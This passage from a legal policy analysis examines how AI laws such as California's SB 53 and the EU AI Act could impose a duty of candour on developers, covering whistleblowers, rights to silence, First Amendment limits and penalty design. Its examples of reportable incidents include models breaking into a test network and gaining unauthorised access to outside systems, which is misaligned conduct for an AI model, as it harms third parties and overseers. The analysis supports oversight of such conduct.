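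Under a broad duty of good faith, an engineer could tell the Attorney General that her employer had concealed an alarming test, even if no specific rule covered that test. However, she would have to judge whether the silence breached a vague duty, and she would lose whistleblower protection if her belief was unreasonable. A list of examples of what breaches the duty would therefore help her as much as it would help the company.

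SB 53's whistleblower protection has other gaps. Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law, and it is unclear which jobs that covers. The law does not protect outside firms that evaluate models, or contractors, whom developers often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in models. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer counts as large.

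A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent. She can claim damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors and a whistleblower's relatives who might face retaliation at work.

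### Questions a company may refuse to answer

In the 1980s the European Commission suspected several chemical companies of fixing the price of plastics. It asked one of them, Orkem, for details of "every step or concerted measure" it might have considered or adopted to support price increases. In *Orkem v Commission*, decided in 1989, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not compel answers that might amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission had to prove the infringement itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (1989) ruled the same way for another company, Solvay, on the same day.

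The Commission can still demand facts, even ones that help to prove its case. According to a case-law summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the company must "cooperate actively" with the investigation. So a duty of candour is compatible with the right recognised in *Orkem*, as long as the authority phrases its questions carefully. The AI Office could ask a developer to list every connection between its test environment and the internet on a given date, and say when staff learned of each one. It probably could not make the developer answer the question "Why did you fail to isolate your models adequately?"

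The root-cause analysis that the Code of Practice requires is harder to classify. If a company writes that its staff dismissed three alerts, it is stating a fact, but one that comes close to proving negligence. Companies that signed the Code agreed to provide such analyses, but it is uncertain whether the Commission could compel a company that had not signed to provide one.

Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. An Italian known as DB, who was suspected of insider dealing, repeatedly postponed his hearing with the financial regulator and then refused to answer its questions. The regulator fined him €300,000 for the insider dealing and €50,000 for failing to cooperate. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can stay silent when their answers might expose them to a criminal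 penalty or an administrative one of a criminal nature, but they cannot use this right to justify delaying tactics or a refusal to attend. eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* notes that the court refused to apply its more restrictive case law on companies to individuals. A reporting duty is therefore legally safer if it falls on the developer and not personally on its engineers.

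American companies lack even the limited protection of *Orkem*. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court made a businessman hand over his companies' records even though doing so might incriminate him personally. The Court did bar prosecutors from telling a jury that he had produced them.

A company that pleads good faith may lose the privilege that covers its conversations with its lawyers. Paul Bilzerian, a corporate raider charged with securities fraud, wanted to testify that he had believed his financial disclosures were lawful. In 1991 a US federal appeals court held that if he did so, prosecutors could question him about what his lawyers had told him. A developer that relied on SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements might also have to choose between its defense and its privilege, especially if it claimed to have thought its statement was legal. If it could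 defend itself by showing that its conduct was reasonable, it would have less need to rely on what it had believed.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The most serious legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts may apply when a law forces a company to disclose something:

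- **Strict scrutiny:** the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without requiring more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review:** courts usually uphold purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service, if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. The name comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising.

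For a long time courts mostly applied the *Zauderer* test to factual disclosures by businesses. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to tell women about services offered by the state, including abortion. The court held that abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many kinds of factual disclosures are controversial. Courts have blocked some cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

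In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X against a state reporting law. According to AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), the law required platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought this went beyond describing existing policies and forced companies to take positions on contested political topics. It also blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments were confidential and went to the Attorney General only on request, so keeping reports private does not necessarily avoid the problem.

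The most useful ruling for AI is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws that require large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let the state demand figures for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. The court treated those figures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It thought the state probably could not require figures for emissions by suppliers and customers, because these were too remote from the company's own business.

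The court also blocked the requirement to report climate-related financial risks. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, companies would have had to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

By analogy, California could probably require a developer to report that its model broke into a test network in seven of ten attempts, because the figure is a fact about the company's own work that customers might want to know. A requirement to predict whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk report. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments. The state could argue that engineers can assess a model's hacking ability without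 taking a political position, but AI risk has also become a political subject, and a court might not see much difference between the two kinds of report. A duty to report what other companies do with a developer's model would raise the same difficulty as a duty to report suppliers' emissions.

California also argued that its climate laws would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court found that the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change. A legislature that wants to compel candour from AI developers should therefore record specific examples of misleading statements before it passes the law. It should also state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part, because California may lose even the valid emissions rules if a judge decides that they cannot stand alone.

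All this could change soon. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013 and left it in force, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. In a separate brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. If the court adopted that view, many reporting duties would be at risk, whether or not they mentioned good faith. Until the courts settle the matter, it is sensible to follow Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask companies for facts about their products and avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

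### When silence is the safest answer

States can punish misleading commercial statements much more easily than they can compel new ones. If they only punish misleading statements, however, a cautious company will say less. American securities law has this problem. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not warned them about a new limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened one of its storage businesses. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the main rule against misleading investors covers half-truths, which mislead by leaving out relevant facts, but not pure omissions, where the company says nothing.

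SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish something whenever they release a new model. Between releases, and on topics the Act does not cover, a company takes no legal risk by saying nothing.

One remedy is to require a short factual statement at fixed times, even if the company has nothing new to report. For example, a developer could have to state every three months how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A zero would then be a statement the regulator could check, and a missing report would itself be a breach. The penalty for failing to report should be at least as high as the penalty for a careless mistake in an honest report. Lawmakers should also keep the exception for honest and reasonable statements, so that companies are not afraid to explain the number.

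### How much to charge for a confession

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 how to set the penalty for someone who reports their own offence. Suppose the regulator discovers a hidden breach with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*. Hiding the breach costs the company *p* × *F* on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than that for a reported breach, the company saves money by reporting.

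For example, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery and a $10 million fine, hiding a breach costs an average of $2 million. A company that can confess for $1.9 million should do so. Deterrence barely falls, because the gain needed to make a breach worthwhile drops only from $2 million to $1.9 million. If there are ten such breaches, the regulator used to discover about two and collect about $20 million. Now it hears about all ten and collects $19 million, without having to track any down. It must still look for unreported breaches, because companies have no reason to confess if the chance of discovery falls to zero.

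Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and falling share prices. Suppose these would cost a developer another $50 million whether it confessed or was caught. Even if the regulator charged nothing for a confession, the company would save money by reporting only if:

50 < *p* × (*F* + 50)

For one violation, with SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 98 per cent. With the EU's maximum fine of €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and the same side costs in euros, a chance of about 8 per cent would be enough. The required chance rises if the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum. With a fine of €60 million, it would have to be above 45 per cent.

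These side costs are only illustrative, and they may be higher if the developer hides the breach. If customers and courts would punish a developer four times as heavily for hiding a breach as for admitting it, being caught would cost $200 million plus the fine. Under SB 53, the developer would then save money by confessing once the chance of discovery reached about 25 per cent. In California, therefore, fear of exposure probably encourages honesty much more than the fine does.

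The chance of discovery also varies widely between breaches. A model that attacks another company leaves traces on that company's computers. A worrying test result may exist only in the developer's files, where outsiders might have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Even with the EU's maximum fine, the expected cost of hiding it would then be only €13 million, compared with €50 million for reporting it. No reduction in the fine can make up that difference. The regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery through inspections, audits and whistleblowers, or reduce the side costs of reporting by keeping the report confidential.

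If the discount were the same for every breach, companies would mainly report breaches they expected to be discovered anyway, which may help to explain why American factories mostly reported minor ones. The discount should also be unavailable to a company that confesses only after a journalist asks about the breach. The EU's cartel policy has a suitable condition. The first member of a cartel to come forward can escape its fine entirely, but only if it gives the Commission important evidence that the Commission does not already have.

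The model also assumes that the company knows about its breach. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability has nothing to report, so the law needs a separate duty to test for one.

### Four ways to write good faith into law

Lawmakers could make good faith a duty in itself, a guide to reading other duties, a factor in setting penalties, or a condition for avoiding them. None of these options solves every problem, but they differ considerably in legal risk:

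| Legal form | Clarity | Proof | Risk in the EU | Risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-standing duty** | Low at first | Authority must show what a reasonable developer would have disclosed | High for immediate fines, lower for orders | High |
| **Rule for interpreting other duties** | Moderate | Authority must prove a breach of the underlying duty | Fairly low | Moderate |
| **Factor in setting penalties** | Fairly high | Authority must prove the breach and any aggravating conduct | Low | Low |
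| **Condition for a safe harbour** | High, with listed conditions | Company must show that it qualifies | Low | Low |

A free-standing duty of good faith is the only form that would require a company to disclose something no other rule covers. It is also the form most open to objections about vagueness and compelled speech, because a company would have to guess what the regulator might find important. An American legislature would do better to list the facts it wants. In Europe, the duty could work if the regulator could fine companies immediately for listed omissions but had to issue an order before punishing anything else.

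**Rule for interpreting other duties.** Courts could use good faith to interpret a developer's existing duties, but not to create a reporting duty where the law has none. This would change little in principle in Europe, where courts already read laws in light of their purpose, though it could help with unclear terms such as "serious incident." Herbosch explains that "serious harm to property," part of that term's definition, seems to mean physical damage, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, because the reporting duty exists to inform the regulator about systemic risks. A company that had read the guidelines would struggle to argue that a fine for hiding such a breach was unforeseeable, though it could still ask a court to reject the Commission's reading. American judges tend to stay closer to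 the text, particularly when a penalty is at stake.

Good faith could be a factor in setting penalties, and American federal sentencing guidelines already treat companies this way. A court starts with a base fine and multiplies it according to a culpability score, which normally begins at five points. With a base fine of $10 million, that score gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. Obstructing the investigation adds three points and raises the range to $16 million to $32 million. A company that promptly reports its own offence before an investigation is imminent, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses five points, which lowers the range to $500,000 to $2 million.

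That is a much larger reward for candour than most AI laws offer, and courts have used the system behind it since 1991. An AI regulator could publish a similar scale, but the scale should not add points when a company makes a valid claim of privilege or refuses to answer a question it has a right to refuse. The main limit is that good faith affects only the size of a penalty, so it makes no difference to a company that has broken no specific rule.

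Good faith could be a condition for a safe harbour. The company is asking for the benefit, so it is reasonable to make it prove that it reported in time, kept its records and fixed the fault. This form also fits American free-speech law best. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit mentioned incentives for voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to compelling companies to speak. But a safe harbour is worth only as much as the penalty it removes. A developer would not admit to something that might cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might do so to avoid a fine of several hundred million euros.

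The EU could adopt the last three forms largely through Commission guidance, without amending the AI Act. California would first have to raise its penalties and list the specific events and test results that developers must report. A free-standing duty would need new legislation in either place, and would be easier to defend after a few years of published decisions had shown companies what it meant.
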